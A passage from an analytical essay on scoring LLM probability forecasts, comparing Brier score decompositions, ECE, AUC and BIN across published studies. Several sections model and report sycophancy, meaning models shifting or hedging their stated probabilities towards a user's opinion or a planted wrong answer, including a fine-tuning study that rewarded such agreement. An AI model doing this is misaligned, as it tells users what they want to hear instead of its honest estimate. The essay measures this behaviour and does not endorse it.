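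According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots in its tournaments average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. Recalibration can stretch the average away from 50%, since averages in the middle of the scale are often too close to it. The limits reduce the very large penalty that the logarithmic scores used by Metaculus give to a confident miss near 0 or 1.

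Most of this evidence concerns models that were no longer among the leaders by December 2026. Still earlier models overstated more plainly. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, notes that models of the GPT-3 generation did worse than chance because they favoured very high and very low probabilities. There appear to be no published calibration results for forecasts by GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The closest results are from the simulated worlds, where Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, including a Claude Fable model and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could.

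The leaderboards don't fill this gap. Cassi AI's system, which led ForecastBench in July 2026, combines forecasts from several models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, another LLM reads the models' reasoning and produces the final number. Even a full set of Brier score components for that system would describe only the combined forecasts, and the individual models could still be overconfident.

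## What does sycophancy do to the components?

Most of the forecasting studies described so far asked models for a probability without mentioning what a user believed. In ordinary conversations, users often reveal their opinions, and a sycophantic model shifts its forecast towards the user's opinion. There appear to be no published figures for Yates's components under this kind of pressure, but a simple model of deference shows what to expect.

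### A weighted average of two opinions

Let F be the forecast a model gives when nobody offers an opinion, and let U be the probability the user suggests. A deferential model reports

F′ = (1 − w)F + wU

where w is the weight it gives to the user. A model with w = 0 ignores the user, and one with w = 1 repeats whatever the user suggests. The DeGroot model of how opinions spread, which *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) applies to groups of language models, uses the same kind of weighted average.

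For bias and slope, deference simply mixes the model's values with the user's. For scatter, the weights are squared and a covariance term appears:

new bias = (1 − w) × bias + w × (Ū − Ȳ)

new slope = (1 − w) × slope + w × (slope of U)

new scatter = (1 − w)² × scatter + w² × (scatter of U) + 2w(1 − w) × (covariance of F and U within outcome groups)

Here Ū is the average suggestion. The slope and scatter of U are what we would get by treating the user's suggestions as forecasts.

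If w = 0.3 for the ten forecasts and users say 0 or 1 at random, half the time each, then over many such questions their suggestions average 0.5, have a slope of zero and a scatter of 0.25, and are unrelated to the model's forecasts. The new bias is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.121 and the new slope is 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14. Compression towards 0.5 with k = 0.7 gives the same bias and slope. The scatter, however, is 0.49 × 0.0765 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.060, compared with 0.037 under compression, so the Brier score is 0.252 rather than 0.230.

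The match is exact because 0.3 × U is either 0 or 0.3, which is the same as 0.15 plus or minus 0.15. Deferring to these users therefore means compressing the forecast and then adding or subtracting 0.15 according to a coin toss. An evaluator who didn't know what the users had said would see a model that hedges and is somewhat noisy.

Other kinds of users leave very different patterns, even though w is 0.3 throughout.

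| Users | Bias | Slope | Scatter | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 0.130 | 0.20 | 0.0765 | 0.247 |
| Say 0 or 1 at random | 0.121 | 0.14 | 0.0600 | 0.252 |
| Right 75% of the time | 0.106 | 0.29 | 0.0544 | 0.187 |
| Always right | 0.091 | 0.44 | 0.0375 | 0.121 |
| Always wrong | 0.151 | −0.16 | 0.0375 | 0.383 |
| Share the model's own leaning | 0.151 | 0.22 | 0.1081 | 0.279 |

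If users are always right, the slope rises to 0.44, of which 0.30 comes from the users. The model looks much better at telling events from non-events, although its own contribution falls from 0.20 to 0.14. If users are always wrong, the slope turns negative.

In the last row, users say 1 when the model's own forecast is above 50% and 0 when it is below. This may be the most realistic case, since people and models often draw on the same news. Deference now makes the forecasts more extreme, moving 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.93, 0.72 and 0.14. The recalibration factor falls from 0.56 to 0.43, and an evaluator would probably diagnose overconfidence rather than deference.

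The Brier score is no better a guide to sycophancy. In this example, deferring with w = 0.3 improves the score if users who say 0 or 1 are right more than about 52% of the time.

### Asking each question with and without the suggestion

To identify deference, an evaluator has to record what the user suggested and ask each question with and without the suggestion. The most informative approach is to ask every question three times in separate conversations: once neutrally, once with a user who expects the event, and once with a user who doesn't.

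Under the deference model, the gap between the last two answers is w if one user says 1 and the other says 0. With w = 0.3, a neutral forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.93 with the first user and 0.63 with the second, a gap of 0.30. The neutral forecasts of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same gap. Compression gives no gap, because the forecast doesn't depend on the user's opinion. Random noise gives gaps that average zero.

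This measurement doesn't need outcomes, so an evaluator can make it before the events happen. It also needs less data than the slope does. If a model's answers to the same question vary by about 10 percentage points, as GPT-5.1's did, the average gap over 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.006, compared with about 0.025 for the slope in the earlier example with 500 questions.

The gap between the model's answers under the two suggestions is a safer measure of deference than the change from its neutral answer. If the neutral answer happens to be unusually high, the next answer will probably be lower whatever the user says. When the user expects no event, that drop is easy to mistake for deference.

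Evaluators still need outcomes to tell whether deference helps or harms the forecasts. They can calculate the components separately for the neutral answers, the answers after correct suggestions and the answers after incorrect ones. They can then vary the proportion of correct suggestions to simulate better or worse informed users.

### Retreating to the middle

A model can also please a user through sycophantic hedging, without adopting the user's view. If the user says an event is certain not to happen, a model that would have given it a 90% probability might give 78% instead, which is less confrontational but still well above even odds.

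Researchers have described the verbal form of this behaviour under several names. *Beacon* (2025) defines "hedged sycophancy" as cautious language that avoids firm disagreement, and reports that it was the most common form of sycophancy in two older models, Gemma 2 27B and Command R. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes "evasive sycophancy", in which a model responds only to the least contested part of what the user wrote, or comments on the user's feelings instead of the claim. These studies classify wording, so they don't measure how far a stated probability would move.

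To include hedging in the deference model, let h be the weight the model puts on 0.5 whenever a user offers an opinion:

F′ = (1 − w − h)F + wU + 0.5h

The gap between the answers to the two users is still w. Their midpoint is 0.5 + (1 − w − h)(F − 0.5), so dividing its distance from 0.5 by F's distance from 0.5 gives the weight left on the model's own forecast. Suppose a model answers 0.9 to a neutral prompt, 0.83 to a user who expects the event and 0.73 to one who doesn't. The gap is 0.10, so w is 0.1. The midpoint is 0.78, which is 0.28 from 0.5, while the neutral answer is 0.40 from it, so the model's own forecast has a weight of 0.7. That leaves 0.2 for h, so this model hedges more than it defers.

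If h is negative, the model becomes more extreme when a user gives an opinion. This could be a sign of what *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) calls "certainty matching", where a model raises or lowers its confidence to match how certain the user seems.

A model might also hedge only when the user disagrees with it. The table compares this behaviour, with k = 0.7, to deference with w = 0.3.

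| Neutral forecast | Deference, user says 1 | Deference, user says 0 | Hedging, user says 1 | Hedging, user says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The hedging model also gives the two users different answers, with an average gap of 0.08 over the ten questions. An evaluator would need to look at the individual answers to avoid mistaking this for slight deference. The hedging model doesn't change its forecast when the user agrees with it, and its forecast never crosses 0.5. Its gap also shrinks as the neutral forecast gets closer to 0.5, whereas the deferential model's gap is always 0.30.

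If users said 0 or 1 at random, this hedging would improve the Brier score of the ten forecasts from 0.247 to 0.238, because the original forecasts were too extreme. The change would still be sycophantic, because the model would be responding to disagreement that carried no information.

### When a user's opinion is evidence

Some deference is reasonable, because users sometimes have information the model lacks. If users say 0 or 1 and are right 75% of the time, the weight w that minimises the expected Brier score of the ten forecasts is about 0.49, so a model with w = 0.3 would defer too little.

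*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from this kind of updating by comparing how models respond to a user's opinion and a stranger's. Models gave a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named stranger's opinion, and then with the same opinion from the user. The questions covered how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether they were acceptable in a given culture. If the stranger's and the user's opinions are equally informative, any extra shift towards the user's is sycophancy.

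This extra shift varied greatly between models. GPT-4o mini's average shifts would move a 50% forecast to about 58% when the opinion was the stranger's and 60% when it was the user's, so most of its apparent deference didn't depend on who held the opinion. Llama 3.2 3B's average shifts would move the same forecast to 48% for the stranger and 63% for the user. Claude Haiku 4.5's extra shift was about as small as GPT-4o mini's.

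Atwell and colleagues also compared each forecast with the one that Bayes' rule implies, given the model's own estimates of the prior probability and the strength of the evidence. Sycophancy generally increased the error when a model had overreacted to the evidence. It usually reduced the error when the model had underreacted, because the user's push happened to be in the right direction, which Atwell and colleagues call being right for the wrong reason. In the deference model, too, the effect on the score depends on where the forecast started.

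More recent models also defer to sources other than the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on multiple-choice questions. A false claim from an apparently credible source changed the models' answers far more often than the same claim from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model is simply trying to please the user.

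Their results also show why a test that uses only false suggestions can be misleading. When half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also fails to use most of the good advice it receives. Instructing models not to be sycophantic similarly made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

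A good paired design therefore includes both correct and incorrect suggestions, and repeats some of them with a different source. The evaluator can then estimate w separately for users, strangers and reliable sources. A low w for users is much more reassuring when w for reliable sources is high.

### How far current models move

The Pander Score is the closest published measure to w. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote 349 propositions on subjects such as history, nutrition and politics, and had two LLMs generate about 32 user messages on each, ranging from sceptical to convinced. The same two LLMs then rated, as a probability, how strongly each message and each reply supported the proposition. For each proposition, Botas and colleagues fitted a line predicting the reply's log-odds from the message's. The score is 100 times the average slope of these lines.

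If a model takes a weighted average of its own log-odds and the user's, this slope is exactly w. A score of 28 then means w = 0.28, close to the value in the worked example. The August 2026 results for the main models follow.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
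| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

The messages in the "instructions" column are requests for work, such as a report or a sign, that takes the claim for granted. Botas and colleagues kept only messages where a good reply should correct a false premise. All 18 models in the full study deferred more on instructions than in conversation.

The sceptical messages in the dataset imply an average belief of 19%, and the credulous ones 78%. If a model would otherwise rate a proposition at 50%, a score of 28 means it would express about 40% to the sceptic and 59% to the believer. The difference between the two answers would be about 5 percentage points with a score of 7 and about 44 with a score of 70.

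An average near zero can hide deference on particular subjects. Claude Fable 5 scored 17 on moral claims and −8 on contested social science, where it moved slightly away from the user's view. The size of the scores also depends on which LLMs run the test. Every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on messages from GPT-5.4 mini than on messages from Gemini 3 Flash. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating w.

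The Pander Score uses no outcomes, so it can't show whether deference made the replies more or less accurate. It would also miss a model that moves its forecast to 50% whenever a user states an opinion, because that model would give sceptics and believers the same answer. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with rigid beliefs could get a good score while ignoring new evidence.

In *PARROT*, Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025) asked 22 models the same 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, first neutrally and then with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as a physician confident that a wrong option is correct. Their main measure is the follow rate, the share of questions on which the model gave the expert's wrong answer. It ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for a small Qwen model, with GPT-4 at 80%.

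The follow rate overstates deference in the better models because it includes questions on which the model had already chosen the expert's wrong answer. GPT-5 gave the expert's answer 47 times, but it had given the same answer without the expert on 35 of those questions, so only 12 of its 1,302 answers changed to the expert's choice. Excluding such questions matters much less for GPT-4, since 920 of its 1,045 matching answers were changes.

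Celebi and colleagues also measured token probabilities. The expert's claim raised GPT-4's probability for the wrong option by 0.69 on average and lowered its probability for the correct option by 0.51. In the deference model, the probability of the expert's option rises by w × (1 − F), which can't exceed w, so GPT-4's w would have to be at least 0.69. For GPT-4.1, the average rise was only 0.02.

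Celebi and colleagues' calibration figures are harder to use. For the questions on which GPT-4 replaced a correct answer with the expert's wrong one, they report that calibration error fell from 0.102 to 0.044. All the new answers were wrong, so the true calibration error for that group is GPT-4's average confidence in them, about 0.95. An error of 0.044 is therefore impossible if confidence was compared with the truth. Celebi and colleagues say that the decrease reflects overconfidence, not better calibration.

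### Why the Brier score can improve when users mislead a model

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, found that Brier scores can improve when users give models bad advice. They gave four open models 800 unfinished conversations and asked how the conversations would end, for example whether both sides of a negotiation would be satisfied. They repeated each question with a correct suggestion and with an incorrect one, then mixed the results to simulate users who were right 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time.

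They used answer coding, which scores the probability that the model's own answer is correct. They got this probability by applying Platt scaling to the model's token probabilities. Without suggestions, the four models were right 56% of the time on average.

| Correct suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions | Brier score without suggestions | Brier score with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.286 | 0.186 |
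| 25% | 37% | 0.262 | 0.238 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.256 | 0.219 |
| 100% | 86% | 0.276 | 0.142 |

Sicilia and colleagues define the "Brier Score Bias" as the Brier score without suggestions minus the score with them, so a positive value means the score improved. When all the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell by 36 percentage points, yet the Brier Score Bias was +0.099.

They attribute this to the variance of the outcomes, V, which in answer coding depends on accuracy. Accuracy fell from 56% to 20% when users were misleading, which reduced V from 0.246 to 0.162. This fall of 0.084 accounts for most of the improvement. It is easier to predict whether an answer is correct when 80% of the answers are wrong than when 44% are.

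The Platt scaling also matters, because it was fitted to answers with and without suggestions and so reflected how often the models were right. A rule that gave every answer the same confidence of 38%, halfway between the two accuracies, would have scored about 0.278 without suggestions and 0.194 with them. These values are close to the published 0.286 and 0.186, so the improvement didn't require any ability to tell which answers were wrong. A model's own stated confidence, with no correction based on past mistakes, might well have scored worse.

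Event coding removes this problem, because the user's suggestions can't change V. In the ten-question example, deferring to users who are always wrong raises the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.383. The conversation data would suit a test of the components, because Sicilia and colleagues know the outcomes and the suggestions, and have answers with and without the suggestions.

The study also shows why U must be defined carefully. Some of the simulated users said they were only about 20% sure of their suggestion. On a yes-or-no question, someone who suggests "yes" but is 20% sure of it is giving "no" an 80% chance. A model that took these users literally would have become more accurate when they suggested the wrong answer. Instead, the four models were right between 8% and 38% of the time, about the same as when the users claimed to be 80% sure. The models seem to have reacted mainly to the answer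 the user named. An evaluator should therefore record the wording of each suggestion as well as the probability it implies.

### Training a model to agree

If training a model to agree damages its probabilities in general, the damage should appear even when no user offers an opinion. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. During training, the model gained 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, lost 1 point for contradicting that answer, and gained 0.2 points for hedging. It also earned a reward for confident language.

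Despite the paper's title, calibration barely changed. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the expected calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Accuracy fell from 55.6% to 54.9%. Sahoo describes the effect as "directional" and suggests that longer training might make it larger, but the result is equally compatible with no effect.

The test questions contained no suggestions from a user. In the deference model, a language model that receives no suggestion reports F regardless of w, so even an extremely sycophantic model could pass this test. The result is evidence about whether the training had side effects on ordinary questions. To measure deference, Sahoo would have needed to repeat the 1,000 questions with both correct and incorrect suggestions and compare the answers.

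## Do the components diagnose failures better than a single metric?

Many studies of LLM forecasts already supplement the Brier score, usually with the expected calibration error (ECE), which measures calibration, and the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures discrimination. Bias, slope and scatter are therefore worth reporting only if they show something these three metrics don't capture.

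ECE is the average absolute gap between forecasts and observed frequencies:

ECE = (1/N) × Σ nₖ |F̄ₖ − Ȳₖ|

In the ten-question example, the gaps are 0.233, 0.267 and 0.05, and their average weighted by group size is 0.17. Murphy's reliability squares these gaps before averaging them.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. In the example, the event has the higher forecast in 13 of the 24 pairs and ties in 7, so the AUC is 16.5 / 24, or 0.69. Yates's slope averages the difference between the two forecasts over the same pairs, while AUC only counts which forecast is higher.

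### Three forecasters on six measures

The table compares the original ten forecasts with the same forecasts compressed towards 0.5 by k = 0.7, and with a constant forecast of 48.4%.

| | Original | Compressed | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.247 |
| ECE | 0.170 | 0.121 | 0.084 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Bias | 0.130 | 0.121 | 0.084 |
| Slope | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
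| Scatter | 0.0765 | 0.0375 | 0 |

Each of the usual metrics is misleading when used alone. The original and constant forecasters have the same Brier score. ECE ranks the constant forecaster first, although its forecasts don't distinguish between questions. AUC is the same for the original and compressed forecasts.

Together, though, the three metrics diagnose the failures quite well. They show that the constant forecaster has no discrimination and that the compressed forecasts are better calibrated than the originals. Compression lowers the slope from 0.20 to 0.14, which could look like a loss of information, but the AUC is unchanged, so the compressed forecasts rank the questions as well as the originals do.

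Yates's components also describe what changed. The slope fell to 0.7 times its old value and the scatter to 0.49 times, which is 0.7 squared, as we would expect from compression. Bias also helps in interpreting ECE, which can't be smaller than the absolute bias and equals it when the forecasts in every bin are off in the same direction. The compressed and constant forecasts are too high in every group, so their ECE equals their absolute bias.

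### Three faults with the same Brier score, ECE and AUC

It is easy to construct cases where the usual metrics fail even when used together. Suppose half of a large set of events each have a 30% chance of happening and the other half each have a 70% chance. Three forecasters can tell the two groups apart, but each misstates every probability by 10 points.

| | Exaggerates | Hedges | Leans high |
|---|---|---|---|
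| Forecasts | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.8 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Bias | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Slope | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Scatter | 0.0756 | 0.0084 | 0.0336 |
| Recalibration factor β | 0.67 | 2 | 1 |

Murphy's terms don't separate them either, since all three have a reliability of 0.01 and a resolution of 0.04. Yates's components keep the sign of the errors, which ECE and reliability discard, and they identify all three faults. These forecasters need different corrections, so an evaluator with only the first three metrics wouldn't know whether to stretch, shrink or lower the forecasts.

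A reliability diagram would also show the difference, but Yates's components are easier to put in a table.

Yates's components can also miss miscalibration. The forecaster described earlier whose middle forecasts are too close to 0.5 and whose outer forecasts are too far from it has no bias and a β of 1, but an ECE of 0.10. An evaluator who also wants to catch errors like these has to report ECE or Murphy's reliability alongside Yates's components.

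### Bias when models read the news

Lu and Zhang (2026) reported enough data in *The Corroboration Illusion* to show how much bias adds to the Brier score in practice. They tested two small open models on 500 ForecastBench questions, with and without news articles from before the forecast date. Only 15% of the events happened. They also reported the mean forecast, so the bias can be calculated, and subtracting its square from the Brier score gives the part of the score that isn't due to bias.

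| Model | News | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Bias | Brier score minus squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | No | 0.159 | 0.183 | 0.707 | 0.18 | 0.127 |
| Qwen | Yes | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.722 | 0.34 | 0.134 |
| Hermes | No | 0.192 | 0.270 | 0.719 | 0.27 | 0.119 |
| Hermes | Yes | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.750 | 0.33 | 0.117 |

Reading news articles made both models' Brier scores much worse, mainly because the models then gave higher probabilities across the questions. This bias accounts for about 0.083 of the 0.091 increase in Qwen's Brier score and for all of the increase in Hermes's. AUC improved slightly, so the articles didn't make the models worse at ranking the questions.

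ECE rose too, and it almost equals the bias in every row, so nearly all the calibration error came from forecasts that were too high. Readers can see this from the mean forecast, which takes no extra work to report, but not from ECE alone.

### Has anyone reported Yates's terms for an LLM?

No published LLM study appears to have reported Yates's slope and scatter yet. Some papers use similar words for different quantities. *ClimateX* (2023) reports a "slope" and a "bias" for models that judge how confident climate experts are in a statement. This slope is the rise in a model's average answer from one level of expert confidence to the next. It ranged from 0.07 to 0.32 over the whole dataset, where 1 would be perfect. It resembles Yates's slope, but the models were predicting experts' opinions rather than events.

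*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) studies an "update slope", which measures how far a forecast moves towards the truth as a model receives more evidence. Jenkins and Cardei gave seven models 40 questions from the prediction market Manifold at four levels of evidence, from none to a full briefing. They also calculated how much Murphy's resolution rose between the first level and the last. Ranking the models by this gain came closer to their ranking by final Brier score (a rank correlation of 0.62) than ranking them by update slope did (0.14).

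That is weak support for using the components. Final resolution is part of the final Brier score, so some agreement is automatic, and with seven models the correlation was not significant (p = 0.069). The evidence had also been written by another LLM that knew the outcomes. When Jenkins and Cardei used a writer that didn't know them, the models' forecasts moved much less and the rankings based on updating no longer showed a clear signal.

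### Predicting Murphy's terms in advance

If the components diagnose failures, researchers should be able to predict which component a particular design will worsen. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) tests such predictions for five ways of organising LLM agents. Every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, which included market prices but not web search. The agents forecast 100 Polymarket questions that resolved after the model's training data ended.

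In the ensemble, three agents answer separately and a program combines their forecasts. In the debate, agents read each other's answers and revise their own. An orchestrator splits the question among specialists and combines their work. A pipeline passes the question through research, analysis and forecasting in turn. In the consensus arrangement, agents keep revising until they nearly agree or have completed three rounds.

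| Arrangement | Predicted reliability | Predicted resolution | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Moderate | High | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Debate | Improves over rounds | Declines over rounds | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Orchestrator | Low | Moderate | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Pipeline | Depends on first stage | Depends on first stage | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
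| Consensus | Very low | Very low | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov count three of the five predictions as upheld: the ensemble, the debate (in part) and the consensus arrangement. This is generous, because only the resolution half of the consensus prediction came true. Reliability is an error, so the consensus arrangement was supposed to have very little of it, but it had the most according to the table, although the text says the orchestrator did. The prediction specifies reliability "relative to the convergence point", meaning the value on which the agents agree, but Murphy's reliability compares forecasts with outcomes, so this qualification doesn't make the prediction correct.

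The debate prediction was about change from round to round, but the published terms describe only the final answers. Resolution was low, as expected, while reliability was in the middle. The pipeline prediction would have fitted almost any result, because nobody measured how well the first stage had worked. The orchestrator prediction failed. Only the ensemble prediction clearly succeeded, but "moderate" and "high" had no numerical definition.

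The differences may also be mostly noise. With 100 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who used the whole scale would have an expected reliability of about 0.017, with a standard deviation of about 0.008. None of the five arrangements is much more than one standard deviation from that value. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tested only the Brier scores for significance, and none of the ten paired t-tests found a significant difference (the smallest p-value was 0.075). They estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to separate the consensus arrangement from the others, but most of the remaining comparisons would need 1,100 to 2,500.

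I think the attempt still counts in favour of decompositions, because we can learn more from a wrong prediction about two components than from a wrong prediction about one score.

### Bias, information and noise

The bias-information-noise (BIN) model is another way to split the Brier score, and LLM researchers have used it. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Bias, Information, Noise* to find out why some groups of people forecast better than others.

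They explain noise with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. One forecaster learns the result of the first toss and says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. Another hears the results of two tosses and believes both belong to the game, though only one does. This forecaster says 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. Yates's terms are easy to calculate for these forecasters.

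| | Hears one relevant toss | Hears one relevant and one irrelevant toss |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of forecasts | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Covariance with outcomes | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Noise (variance minus covariance) | 0 | 0.125 |
| Slope | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Scatter | 0.0417 | 0.1667 |
| Brier score | 0.125 | 0.250 |

The forecaster who hears only the relevant toss has scatter but no noise, like any calibrated forecaster with partial information. In this game, noise is exactly the excess scatter, so it fits Yates's description of a response to things unrelated to the event better than scatter does.

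The full model doesn't work with the probabilities directly. It assumes that an event happens when a hidden, normally distributed quantity Z* is above zero, and that the forecaster relies on an imperfect reading of it, Z. The three components are

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = Cov(Z, Z*)

noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z*)

The forecaster, unaware of any bias or noise, then converts Z into a probability. Satopää and colleagues chose this hidden scale because it has no limits. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so a large bias leaves less room for noise, and the researchers consider the two almost impossible to separate on the probability scale.

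BIN depends on its assumptions and has no separate term for overconfidence, which it counts as noise. Hedging is a bigger problem because a hedger's forecasts vary less than their covariance with the outcomes would justify. This would require negative noise, which the model doesn't allow. Yates's terms are better for detecting hedging.

Satopää and colleagues also objected that older decompositions lacked estimates of uncertainty. This is less of a problem now because Dimitriadis and Puke provide significance tests for a version of Murphy's terms.

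In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, BIN changed the explanation for why a training programme worked. The organisers designed the training to reduce biases such as neglecting base rates, and it lowered the average Brier score of people working alone from 0.21 to 0.19. According to the model, less noise improved the score by 6.2% and less bias by only 0.8%, while information made no difference. Because each component's effect depends on the other two, Satopää and colleagues averaged its contribution over all six possible orders of the components.

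The components can also help in choosing a remedy. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information. Averaging should therefore help a noisy forecaster much more than a biased one.

### Similar scores after different training

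Turtel and colleagues provide the best evidence that LLMs with similar scores can make different errors. They trained copies of one model on five scoring rules, all of which reward honest probabilities but penalise errors differently in different parts of the probability scale. For example, the logarithmic rule penalises confident mistakes very heavily, while the Beta(8,8) rule puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%.

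The last three columns show how much each BIN component improved on the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's estimated Brier score.

| Training rule | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Bias | Noise | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |
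| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7% | −1.6% | 3.7% |

The logarithmic and Brier models reach almost the same Brier score, but the logarithmic model has less noise and the Brier model has more information. This difference is already partly visible in ECE and AUC, since the logarithmic model is better calibrated and the Brier model discriminates better.

BIN adds more to the diagnosis of Beta(8,8). Beta(8,8)'s estimated information gain is almost three times the logarithmic model's, but its AUC is slightly lower, apparently because of noise. AUC alone would suggest that its forecasts contain less information.

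That diagnosis can be tested by combining several answers, which should remove noise that differs between them. Turtel and colleagues also scored the median of each model's five answers. This improved the untrained model's Brier score by 0.0073 but Beta(8,8)'s by only 0.0030, although BIN's noise estimate is higher for Beta(8,8). Much of that estimated noise is probably an error that recurs in every answer, such as exaggeration. An evaluator who took the estimate to mean random variation would have overestimated the benefit of combining answers.

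The five-way comparison rests on a single training run per rule, so chance may explain some of the differences. Turtel and colleagues repeated only the logarithmic and Brier conditions, with three runs each. The order of the Brier scores reversed, with 0.1651 for the logarithmic rule and 0.1662 for the Brier rule. Average AUC was 0.7395 for both, indicating no difference in discrimination, but the BIN estimates again showed more information for the Brier rule and less noise for the logarithmic rule.

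Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which develops forecasting models and built the dataset with its own software. The other two, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, helped create the BIN model. An independent replication would be valuable, though these ties don't make the results wrong.

### Do components reveal causes?

Even an accurate component describes an error without identifying its cause. For example, a model that defers to users who guess at random can have the same bias and slope as a model that hedges. Satopää and colleagues say they study the effects of noise, "not the exact causes".

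Reading a model's reasoning can reveal causes that no component would. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions with and without news snippets, and found three recurring failures when they added news:

- Recency bias: a model correctly doubted that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, then changed its mind after reading about record highs.
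- Rumour overweighting: a model correctly rejected the idea that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then accepted it after reading headlines that called the increase likely.
- Definition drift: asked whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March, a model read snippets about the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered a question about that instead.

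All three failures could lower the slope and add excess scatter, so an evaluator couldn't tell them apart using only the components. Karkar and Chopra report accuracy, Brier scores and ECE, which don't distinguish the failures any better.

Some of those Brier scores also look wrong. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, the score could not have been above 0.34, even with complete confidence in every wrong answer. The prompt asked for a "confidence" without specifying in what, so the scoring probably treated some confidence in "no" as confidence in "yes", as in Nel's benchmark. Calculating components from these scores would produce a false diagnosis.

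The components narrow down the causes worth testing, which is the best reply to the objection. If news raised a model's mean forecast but did not change its slope, it would be reasonable to test first whether rumours were the cause, and an evaluator could delete the speculative sentences and ask the model again. If the slope fell while the bias stayed the same, it would make more sense to check whether the model had understood the question, for example by spelling out the acronyms.

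A reader suggested that GPT-4 forecast politics better than science because it had seen some of the outcomes in training. In *are language models good at making predictions*, dynomight replied that leaked outcomes should mainly improve resolution, whereas GPT-4's advantage on politics was mostly in calibration. This makes leakage a less likely explanation for the gap but doesn't rule it out.

*Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) tested whether its LLM forecaster simply favoured low numbers. The forecaster gave much lower probabilities on average than the human prediction market did. Most of the events didn't happen, so a habit of giving low numbers could have produced good Brier scores without any skill. The researchers reversed every question, asking for example whether a candidate would not become president, and subtracted the answer from 1. If a low forecast reflects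 a judgement about the event, the model should give the reversed question a high probability, but if the model merely favours low numbers, it should give both versions a low one.

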